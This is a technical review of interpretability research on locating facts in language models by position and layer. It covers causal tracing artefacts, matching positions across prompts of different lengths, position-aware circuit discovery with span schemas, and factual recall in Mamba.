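*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models gather some of a phrase's sentiment at the following comma, which has no sentiment of its own. Patching the full phrase reduced performance by 75 per cent, patching only the values before the comma by 38 per cent, and patching only those at the comma by 37 per cent, so the contributions of the different positions added up. The researchers froze the attention patterns so that the model could not shift attention away from the commas.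 Patching only the emotional words would have missed about half of the effect.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found signs that a vision-language model needs several groups of positions at once. In block 24 of Qwen-3B, replacing the states at image positions scored 0.374 on the study's measure of recovery, and replacing those at text positions scored 0.364. Replacing all prompt positions scored 0.879, well above the two scores' sum of 0.738. Some of the difference could come from prompt positions that belong to neither group. By that depth, attention can also have moved visual information from image positions to text positions.

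Information can also move from one group of positions to another partway through the layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a model that chooses between options with names and descriptions, and corrupts the prompt by swapping the names. Patching clean states into the name tokens restored 0.93 of the original preference at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16 and essentially nothing at layer 24. Patching the description tokens restored almost nothing at any layer. Patching names, descriptions and markers together restored at least 0.86 at every layer. By layer 24, then, either the information must be at the markers, or restoring the preference must require patching several of these groups together.

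*Spontaneous Context Restoration* found a similar shift in a 10-layer model. At layer 0, patches at corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of patches at clean ones. By layers 3 and 4, patches at clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the position where the model makes its prediction. How concentrated the same information looks can therefore depend on the layer being patched.

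### Noise, swapped subjects and windows of layers

The peak at the last subject token depends partly on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers. When they added noise to the subject, they found the familiar peak around layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak hardly stood out. Across different window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with a swapped subject.

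Zhang and Nanda also saw noise disrupt normal processing in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". The attention heads that copy the correct name normally put 0.58 of their attention on it. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. This disruption is a reason to distrust noise, but it does not explain why noise makes the peak for facts *higher*. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with swapped tokens.

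They also compared token positions by summing the effects over all layers at the last subject token and dividing by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise on subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Swapping the subject instead of adding noise flattens the peak across layers but makes the subject's last token stand out more from its other tokens. The choice of measure matters at least as much. With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens together have a larger effect than the last token.

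Windows can exaggerate a peak too. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several neighbouring layers at once with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. When they used noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, as in the original study, windows of three, five and ten layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Neighbouring layers may do something together that none does alone, or a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

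Some windows cover neighbouring positions as well as layers. A window over layers alone does not test whether positions work together. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) patched two layers and two neighbouring tokens at a time in a small GPT-2 model that they had trained on multi-step arithmetic. When the steps came in order, the effects clustered at the end of each six-token step. The window blurs which of two neighbouring tokens matters, so they also checked the result by limiting how far back the model could attend. The model failed completely when it could attend to only six tokens, and recovered rapidly once it could attend to the previous step's result.

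### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a model needs to recall a fact and whether other layers could do the same job. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

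They first looked for the layer by which the model has finished processing Merkel's name. They copied the state at the name from one layer into every later layer, so that it could not change any further. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer whose copied state still let the model output "German".

Next, they searched for layers before that point that the model could do without. They ran the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", and saved the states at his name. They then passed Merkel's state only through a chosen set of layers and gave Gates's states to the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel. The search started at the embedding and skipped as many layers as possible at each step. The result was a path, a set of layers that together suffice.

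Finally, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the original finishing point. This often revealed a second path.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average final layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the main path, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
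| Average final layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the second path, including the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |

For about a third of prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also combine the beginning of one path with the end of the other and still get the right answer. They suggest this may help explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing. An edit may work at any stage the computation has to pass through, no matter where the model stores the fact.

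The finished state at the end of a path was often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all later layers but left Gates's states in the earlier ones, LLaMA failed on 44.5 per cent of its main paths and Qwen on 56.05 per cent. This may be partly because other positions read from the name before its state is complete. In LLaMA, about half of the main paths included at least one layer that had to pass information directly to later positions.

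All of this redundancy is across *layers*. The experiment patches the entity's position, which can be a single token or all the tokens of the name, so it does not compare the last subject token with the others. It does provide some evidence against a second copy elsewhere in the prompt, because the model lost the correct answer in more than 99 per cent of main paths when Hochman and colleagues replaced the finished state with Gates's. However, Gates's state also promotes "English", so it could have overwhelmed a weaker copy of "German" at another position.

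The search does not try every combination, so it probably understates how many paths exist, but models may not use the second paths in ordinary runs. The depth of these paths also depends on the intervention. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the same entity instead of Gates's, LLaMA's second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, although their length barely changed.

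### Real recall, heuristics and guesses

A sharp average peak can come from only part of the sample. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the pool used for the original tracing result. They judged that 510 could be answered by a shortcut, such as guessing a nationality from the sound of a name. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

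New datasets for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 separate four situations. In exact recall, the model gives a correct and consistent answer about a well-known subject, with no obvious shortcut available. The heuristics examples are confident answers that match a known bias and concern invented people, about whom the model cannot know anything. Guesses are answers of the right type that change when the prompt is reworded. The fourth set contains ordinary text whose next word is not a fact.

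Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. No position was decisive for heuristic answers, and the late layers at the final position mattered most for guesses and ordinary text. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in roughly equal parts, the average still showed the peak at the last subject token, although two-thirds of the examples did not show it on their own.

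Blocking attention from the final position to the subject gave a similar split. It lowered the answer's probability by about 80 per cent for exact recall, 40 per cent for guesses and 7 per cent for ordinary text. The last subject token therefore matters more for exact recall than the earlier averages suggested, and less for the other ways a model can reach a correct answer.

Saynova and colleagues say that their sorting filters miss some shortcuts, and their results vary with the probability the model assigns to its answer. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL are rewordings of only 191 facts.

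### Whether a weaker peak is still a localized one

A defender of causal tracing can reply that the peak remains despite these findings. Swapping subjects lowers it, patching single layers localizes the effect less clearly than patching windows of layers, and several sets of layers may be able to retrieve a fact, but the subject's tokens still matter more than most of the prompt.

The reply supports only the broad region of layers that average traces had already suggested. The second paths that Hochman and colleagues describe suggest that even this region can shift when an intervention blocks the usual route.

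The reply is stronger for token position. Exact recall gives a clear peak at the last subject token, and when effects are measured in probability, swapping the subject raises that token's share relative to the middle of the name. With logit differences, which Zhang and Nanda prefer, the ratio falls to 1.22, so the effect is not sharply concentrated at the last token. Saynova and colleagues kept the original tracing settings, including noise. Repeating their exact-recall experiment with swapped subjects and logit differences would be a better test of the claim.

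Even a high peak does not show that the other positions are unnecessary. To test that, a researcher would also restore every position except the last subject token. Full recovery would show that the other positions contain a sufficient copy of the information, while failure would show that the last subject token supplies something they cannot replace.

### Answers that need several parts of the prompt

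Localizing an answer to one position is harder to defend when the answer depends on more than one piece of information in the prompt. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three answers, such as cities in a country. To choose the second city, a model has to know the country and avoid repeating the first city. In separate experiments, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject and to the previous answers. In each, restoring the most effective states raised the probability of the correct next answer by around 0.55 or more.

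Two gains of 0.55 add up to more than 1, so they cannot be separate shares of one probability. Both pieces are necessary for the model, much like the two parts in the table above. Adding noise to the subject alone would not have revealed the role of the first city.

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, studied answers that come from the prompt instead of the model's memory. They wrote passages that contradicted known facts, for example by implying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and restored groups of states in Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL. They conclude that answering from the passage is a distributed process, unlike recalling a fact. Restoring states in groups makes a distributed effect easier to detect but shows less precisely where it comes from.

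Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced how a model does a task in which the answer changes partway through the prompt. Box R starts with a rabbit, Box S with a sock and Box T with a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the items in boxes R and S, followed by a question about what Box R contains. The model could update its record of every box as soon as it processes the swap instruction, or it could keep the original record and work out the effect of the swap when it answers.

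Their results favour the second explanation. In Gemma 2 9B, they changed the box in the question, the box it swaps with, and the object in separate experiments, each with 300 examples. Information about the sock reached the final position directly from its first mention in the prompt, while information about the boxes got there through the swap instruction and the question.

Oh and Demberg also compared patches at the full stop after the swap and at the colon after "Answer". The patch at the full stop had a limited effect, mainly on questions about one box, while the patch at the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three boxes. Some of that difference is expected, because all the information has to reach the colon before the model can answer. The limited effect at the full stop is better evidence, since a complete updated record there should have changed the answers for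 both swapped boxes.

Oh and Demberg also tested what kind of information the model uses at the colon. They replaced only the attention pattern of a group of heads, using the pattern from a prompt in which the answer was in a different place. This raised the logit of the object at that place in the original prompt by 6.79. In a control, using the pattern from a prompt with different objects but the answer in the same place raised the logit of the new object by only 0.26. These heads therefore seem to direct the model to a position without carrying the object itself.

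The computation is spread over several token positions but uses relatively few attention heads. Keeping only 38 of Gemma 2 9B's 672 heads gave an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. Oh and Demberg caution that these circuits may leave out backup heads. Their main experiments use only one swap and single-token objects.

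## Matching positions between prompts of different length and wording

One extra word in a prompt can put tokens with different roles at the same index in the two runs. In the example below, each word is one token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The | museum | called | the | Louvre | is | in | |
| Corrupted | The | famous | museum | called | the | Prado | is | in |

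A patch at position 5 copies the clean state of "Louvre" onto the second "the" and leaves "Prado" untouched. The corrupted run now contains both museums, and later positions can attend to either. A patch at position 6 overwrites "Prado" with the clean state of "is". This may lower the score for "Madrid" and so raise the logit difference, which would look like evidence that position 6 holds the answer. The corrupted run makes its prediction at position 8, which doesn't exist in the clean run.

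Copying "Louvre" onto "Prado" instead fixes most of this, but perhaps not all of it. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the residual stream, as the research note *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* explains, so a state moved from position 5 to position 6 may still contain some information about position 5.

### What the usual remedies leave out

Most studies avoid the problem by writing prompts of equal length. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) builds corrupted prompts for four tasks by changing only the detail that decides the answer and keeping the number of tokens fixed. This excludes any corruption that adds or removes material. It also excludes swaps between names with different token counts, even when the difference is irrelevant to the task. The LessWrong post *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* gives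 the example of "Alexander", which is one token, and "Neel", which is two. Selecting subjects of equal token length probably favours common names, since tokenisers tend to split rare ones.

Labels such as "last subject token" can match positions between prompts of different lengths, but they leave unlabelled tokens out of the analysis. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They labelled five tokens: "Mary", the first "John", the token after it, the second "John" and the last token. When they replaced states with averages, they computed a separate average for each of their 15 templates to avoid mixing grammatical roles.

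It is also possible to let the lengths differ and estimate which positions correspond. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for prompts with marked sections such as TASK and CONSTRAINT. It uses the markers as anchors and maps the positions between them in proportion:

$$p' = a_{\text{dst}} + \frac{p - a_{\text{src}}}{b_{\text{src}} - a_{\text{src}}}\,(b_{\text{dst}} - a_{\text{dst}})$$

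The segment runs from $a_{\text{src}}$ to $b_{\text{src}}$ in one prompt and from $a_{\text{dst}}$ to $b_{\text{dst}}$ in the other, and interpolation maps positions between them proportionally. If the segment covers positions 20 to 30 in the first prompt and 40 to 60 in the second, position 25 maps to position 50. The mapped position is in the right section but may not be on the right word. Interpolation also can't match a section that exists in only one prompt. In one of the study's cases, the prompts have 166 and 142 tokens, and the difference is a 24-token section that sets a time limit, which is the section the experiment is about.

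### Scores that ignore position

Adding up scores over all positions avoids the need to match them. Researchers often do this when they search automatically for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) object in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that such methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position, so an attention head that matters only at one name is included in the circuit at all of them.

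Summing a connection's scores across positions can cause two errors. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, so a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. Small effects at many positions can also add up to more than a large effect at one. For example, a connection that scores 1.5 at each of two positions gets a total of 3, which ranks it above a connection that scores 2 at a single position.

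To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's connections for indirect object identification with and without it. The top 1 per cent of the two rankings differed by 17.1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when they applied a single ranking method to different subsets of the data. For the second error, the figures were 17.5 and 3.6 per cent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) later found that 7 to 13 per cent of the total absolute score cancelled across positions in five models, on prompts with a repeated sequence. Summing across positions therefore preserves most of the signal, but the loss may still be enough to change which connections rank highest.

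### Separating edge scores by position

Haklay and colleagues build on edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Patching every edge directly would be very expensive, since Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million edges on an average indirect-object prompt once each position counts separately. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead:

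$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $z_u$ is the sending component's output on the original prompt $x$, and $z_u^*$ is its output on the altered prompt. $M$ is the measure of performance, often the logit difference, and the gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive $M$ is to the receiving component's input. If the sender's output changes by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

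The original method, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. It fails when the gradient is zero, so it can't be used with measures that are at their minimum before any patching.

For edges within one position, separating positions only requires leaving the scores unsummed. Edges between positions need a new calculation, because information crosses positions inside attention heads. The output of a head at position $t$ is

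$$z_t = W_O\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K_t^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_t\right)$$

The head compares the query $q_t$ with the keys in $K_t$, one for each position up to $t$, to determine how much attention each position gets. The values in $V_t$ hold the information the head copies from those positions. $W_O$ turns the result into a vector for the residual stream, and $d$ is the dimension of a key.

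Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) replaces one query, key or value with its counterpart from the altered prompt. It recomputes the head's output, $z_t^*$, and estimates the effect:

$$g(e) \approx (z_t^* - z_t)^\top \nabla_{z_t} M(x)$$

Replacing the value from an earlier position changes what the head copies from there, while replacing the key changes how much attention that position gets. The two replacements can therefore be scored separately.

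To build a circuit, the algorithm starts from the output at the final position and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. It then removes anything with no path from the input.

### Grouping tokens by role

Averaging these scores over examples brings back the alignment problem. Haklay and colleagues address it with a dataset schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover the whole prompt. "War" fills the subject span in one prompt and "Black Plague" fills it in another, although the names have different lengths. The score of an edge between two spans is

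$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_S^x(e)} g_x(e')$$

$D$ is the dataset, and $f_S^x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that connect the two spans. If the first span has three tokens and the second has one, the inner sum adds three scores for each such connection. Cancellation and overestimation can therefore still happen inside a long span.

Writing schemas by hand takes time, so Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, write them. It drafted schemas from three groups of five examples, merged the drafts, and assigned the tokens of each prompt to spans. An automatic check required every span to appear in order and every token to belong to exactly one span.

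The quality varied between runs. For one task in GPT-2 small, the share of prompts that passed the check ranged from 48.1 to 92.4 per cent over three runs, and the researchers used the best run. Agreement with a person who applied the same schemas by hand ranged from 81.5 to 100 per cent.

In a second version, Claude also saw which tokens mattered to the model under study. Each token got a saliency score from its embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$:

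$$s(t) = \lVert \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} M(x) \rVert$$

A softmax turned these scores into shares that add up to one. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the method marked every token whose share was above $1/n$, or about 6.7 per cent in a 15-token prompt. Claude was to give a token its own span if the method marked it in many examples.

### How small the circuits became

Haklay and colleagues tested three tasks, using 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it.

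| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small |
| Winobias | "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" | Llama-3-8B |

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a prompt with a later year. Llama-3-8B scored 0 per cent because its tokeniser splits a year into its first three digits and its last one, so a prompt that ends in "17" is unfamiliar to it. Even a perfectly aligned template may therefore suit only one tokeniser. Winobias tests gender bias in interpreting pronouns, and the researchers used only prompts on which the model made the stereotyped mistake, such as choosing the nurse as the person a pronoun refers to.

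Their main measure, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone predicts the same token as the full model. Circuits with positions reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits without them, and with orders of magnitude fewer in the greater-than task. Some of this reduction comes from how they count edges, since a circuit without positions must include each edge at every position, but the result does show that most of those copies are unnecessary.

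Saliency scores improved the automatic schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. For the greater-than task, without saliency scores, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The human schema and the schema made with saliency scores both separated the first two digits from the last two, and their small circuits were more faithful.

Small Winobias circuits often gave the correct profession, even though the full model had been wrong on all of these prompts. The biased answer became more common as the circuits grew. A circuit that reproduces only part of the model's computation can therefore behave better than the model, which makes it a poor explanation of the bias.

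*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Haklay and colleagues used the same procedure to compare all their circuits, so their ranking of the circuits is more reliable than the exact scores.

A schema's spans must come in the same order in every example. In the indirect-object task, the answer is sometimes the first name and sometimes the second, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the prompts into two datasets. A single span for both names would have mixed their signals. Schemas also need words to label, and the thought positions in latent-reasoning models have none.

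### Roles such as "second name in the sentence"

The split holds the order of the names constant, but GPT-2 small uses that order to find the answer. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry this information to the final position, where it directs the last group of heads to "Mary" instead of "John".

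The information consists of a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the heads that detect the repetition. Altering the position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the heads that pass the information on. Using a different name in the same place produced less than 8 per cent of that drop.

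*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a regression that estimates both contributions to the logit difference:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{token}}$$

If each signal counts as 1 normally and −1 when inverted, the predicted lead for "Mary" is normally 3.30. Inverting only the position signal changes it to −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, so the model should rank "John" above "Mary" even though the token signal still favors "Mary".

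"Position" here seems to mean the order of the names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the signal as steering attention away from the name in first or second position. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* reports that the signal also works when patched between templates whose names are at different token indices. A signal that encoded only the absolute index would not transfer between them.

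A state patched from one prompt into another can have a different effect there even when the prompts match token by token. For example, a state that encodes "avoid the first name" rules out "John" in "When John and Mary" but "Mary" in "When Mary and John", so copying it to the same position in the other prompt changes which name it rules out.

Models also seem to track order when they match items in a list. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model gives the same abstract label to the $k$-th entity and its attribute, regardless of what they are. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a small set of directions that mainly encode this order. By changing a model's states along these directions, they could change its answer about what was in Box Z to "the stone" or "the map". *Mixing Mechanisms*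 (2025) proposes that, besides using order, models can find an answer through the entity named in the question or through a pointer to the answer itself.

Evidence that models count words is weaker. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* gave GPT-2 small a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, predicted which of the seven words a token belonged to. Among tokens at the same absolute position, the probe's predictions still leaned towards the correct word, most clearly for the early words. The post does not report the accuracy, and the probe could have used other clues, such as whether a token begins with a space.

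The experiment also did not test whether the model uses this information, and it may not. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that when a prompt describes several people in turn, the tokens for the second person also hold information about the first. Patching the first person's tokens changed the model's answer about the first person, but patching the second person's tokens did not.

### Whether a schema finds the model's units or imposes them

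Haklay and colleagues allow schemas to be based on grammar, meaning or knowledge of the model, and acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for a good schema. Their results give some support to the view that schemas can correspond to real units, since splitting the year in the right place made small circuits more faithful. The comparison with circuits that ignore position is weaker evidence, because almost any sensible division might do better than none. Schemas with the same number of spans but arbitrary boundaries would be a better control.

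Human schemas are also an uncertain benchmark. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3-8B, automatic schemas did slightly better than the human one, which researchers had designed for GPT-2 small, but repeated runs showed no clear difference. A later paper co-written by Tal Haklay warns that human experts' explanations of circuits can be subjective or incomplete. Variengien, a researcher on the indirect-object study, has said that GPT-2 small might use different circuits for different templates, which the study's averages over all templates would not have shown.

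Another approach is to learn the matches from data. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose which tokens to patch between two prompts in Llama3-8B. To change the country associated with "Vienna is in" using "I love Paris", the network matches "nna" with "Paris". Their benchmark score averages the success rates for changing the intended attribute and for leaving others alone. HyperDAS scored 84.7 per cent, against 76.0 per cent for a method that always used the last token of the entity.

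The learned positions depended on the design, however. For city names of three tokens, the best version usually read from the last token of one name but wrote to the second-to-last token of the other. A version that had to treat both prompts alike used the last token in each, and its average score was only 76.9 per cent. A more flexible method can also more easily insert information that the model would not normally use at a given position, so the best version's higher score does not show that the model stores the attribute at the second-to-last token. Sun and colleagues restricted the information available to the network and penalised it for matching one token to many, but they still regard such insertion as a risk.

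Moving states between differently worded prompts would test a schema more directly than faithfulness curves, which measure only whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers. If "first name" is a unit the model uses, a state from that span should have the same effect in another template, whatever its token index. The position signal in GPT-2 small passes this kind of test.

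## Tracing facts by position in Mamba

Attention lets a transformer access each earlier token separately. Mamba, a family of recurrent language models released in 2023, has no attention. Each layer processes the text from left to right and stores information from earlier tokens in a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory. By the end of a sentence, that memory may hold something from every word, so it is less obvious that a fact should be tied to a particular token position.

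### Residual stream and recurrent state

Mamba does keep a residual stream, with one vector for each token position and layer, so researchers can draw the same grid as for a transformer. The recurrent state is a separate memory inside each layer, which the layer updates at every token $t$:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from the current token, $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and $B_t$ sets how strongly the new input enters. A third matrix, $C_t$, maps the state to the layer's output, $y_t = C_t s_t$. Mamba computes all three matrices from the text, so it can keep information from some tokens longer than from others.

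As an example of how this affects patching, suppose the state and inputs are single numbers, with $A = 0.5$, $B = 1$, and a starting state of zero. The clean inputs (4, 2, 0) produce the states 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2. The corrupted inputs (0, 0, 0) leave the state at 0 throughout.

| Restored in the corrupted run | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Share of the clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
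| Input 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Input 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| State $s_2$ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 100% |

Restoring the state at token 2 recovers everything, although only half of it came from token 2, because a state patch at one position also restores what earlier tokens contributed to the state. Restoring $s_3$ would also recover 100 per cent, even though the third input was zero in both runs.

In a transformer, the state at "Tower" may also hold information from "Eiffel", but later tokens can still attend to "Eiffel" directly. A recurrent layer gets almost all its information about earlier tokens through its state, so replacing the state replaces nearly all of that information.

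The exception is a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens before it. It comes just before the recurrence, so $x_t$ already contains some of the neighbouring tokens. Each layer also has a gate, $g_t$, computed from the current token alone, which scales what the layer reads from its memory:

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + W_o\,(y_t \otimes g_t)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. The matrix $W_a$ feeds the convolution and the recurrence, $W_g$ feeds the gate, and $W_o$ writes the product into the residual stream. This block replaces both the attention and the MLP of a transformer layer.

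### The early and late sites in Mamba-2.8b

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran the first causal tracing experiment on Mamba in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. They compared Mamba-2.8b, then the largest Mamba language model, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They used 400 facts covering six relations, such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport. To corrupt a prompt, they replaced its subject with one that had a different answer, so "Michael Jordan professionally played" became "Pelé professionally played". They measured the normalised indirect effect.

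The patches replaced residual-stream vectors and the outputs of each block, but not the recurrent state. Restoring a residual-stream vector is more like restoring an input in the example above than restoring the state, because the vector enters the next layer's recurrent state, which already holds information from corrupted tokens.

Up to layer 46, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect only at the last subject token. After that, restoring it there had a negligible effect, while restoring it at the final position fully recovered the answer. These are the two familiar sites, but the switch between them was sharper than in Pythia.

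The components inside each layer matched less closely. In Pythia, as in GPT models, MLP outputs mattered at the early site but not the late one. Sen Sharma and colleagues restored Mamba's components in windows of ten layers and found none with this pattern. The recurrent output $y$ had a large effect only at the late site, much like attention, while the full block output had large effects at both sites. The gate came closest to the MLP pattern, but its effects were very weak.

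To test which paths the early site depends on, they then restored the residual stream at the last subject token while freezing one component's outputs there at their corrupted values. Before about layer 27, recovery fell most when they froze the block output, less when they froze the gate, and least when they froze the recurrent output. At the final position, freezing either the block output or the recurrent output reduced recovery in layers 47 to 50.

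Freezing the block output also removes the contributions of the gate and the recurrence, so it was bound to do the most damage. To isolate the contribution of $W_o$, Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of restoring $y$ and $g$ from the effect of restoring the block output. A clear effect remained at the early site, which they take as evidence for the role of $W_o$.

A simpler explanation is that the early site in Mamba may need the recurrence and the gate at once. $W_o$ is identical in both runs, so restoring the block output is equivalent to restoring $y$ and $g$ together. The subtraction therefore gives the interaction between them, the same quantity as in joint patching. An interaction is unsurprising because the block multiplies $y$ and $g$. For example, if their clean values are 4 and 1 and their corrupted values are both 0, restoring either one alone still gives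 a product of 0, but restoring both gives 4.

### Editing three different matrices

Sen Sharma and colleagues also applied ROME, the rank-one editing method from the original tracing study, to each of the three matrices separately. They tested the edits on the first 2,000 CounterFact examples, using a single score that combined whether the edit worked, whether it still worked when the prompt was reworded, and whether it left similar subjects unchanged.

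Editing any of the three matrices gave high scores across a range of early and middle layers. $W_o$ worked best overall. Edits to $W_a$ in early layers often failed on reworded prompts, and edits to $W_g$ became unreliable at some middle layers. For both $W_g$ and $W_o$, success on reworded prompts fell after about layer 43, near the layer where restoring the last subject token stopped having an effect.

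That agreement suggests that changing the subject's state is too late once the needed information has passed to later tokens. It does not identify where Mamba stores a fact. Hase and colleagues had already shown for transformers that an edit can succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect, and an edit that works in three different matrices is weak evidence that any particular one stores the fact.

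Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested how the model gets from the subject to the answer. For each relation, they replaced the computation that follows the subject's enriched state with a single linear function estimated from five examples. The function gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models on relations with many possible answers.

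### Why one route is hard to block

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used to follow facts through transformers, sets the attention weight between two chosen positions to zero. Mamba has no such weight, but its recurrence is linear, so the contribution of token $k$ to what the layer reads at token $q$ has an exact formula:

$$C_q\left(\prod_{r=k+1}^{q} A_r\right)B_k x_k$$

In the scalar example, with $C = 1$, token 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 to the reading at token 3. It seems a researcher could subtract this amount and leave everything else unchanged.

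The convolution prevents that because it covers four tokens in Mamba-2.8b, so information from token $k$ also enters $x_{k+1}$, $x_{k+2}$ and $x_{k+3}$, and the recurrence carries those forward as well. Token $k$'s share of each can't simply be subtracted, because the model applies a nonlinear function, SiLU, after the convolution. Suppose token $k$ and a neighbour each add 1 to the input of SiLU. SiLU turns 1 into about 0.73 and 2 into about 1.76. Token $k$ therefore raises the output by about 0.73 if its contribution is added first and 1.03 if it is added second, so it has no single correct share.

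Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to block a token by subtracting only its direct contribution, but Mamba could often still use that token, both when copying text and when recalling facts.

They therefore blocked a token's information from reaching *any* later token. They replaced the input to the convolution at that token's position with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten layers at a time. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed on 700 facts.

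- **Tokens outside the subject** mattered most in the early-to-middle layers, where blocking them cut the probability by up to 50 per cent. These tokens express the relation.
- **The subject's tokens** mattered at two depths. The drop in the earliest layers probably reflects the model combining the parts of a name, and the drop at layers 43 to 48 fits the late movement of subject information towards the answer.
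- **The last subject token alone** mattered most around layers 20 and 21. In later layers, blocking it did less damage than blocking the whole subject. In "Eiffel Tower", the pieces of "Eiffel" say more about the subject than "Tower" does.

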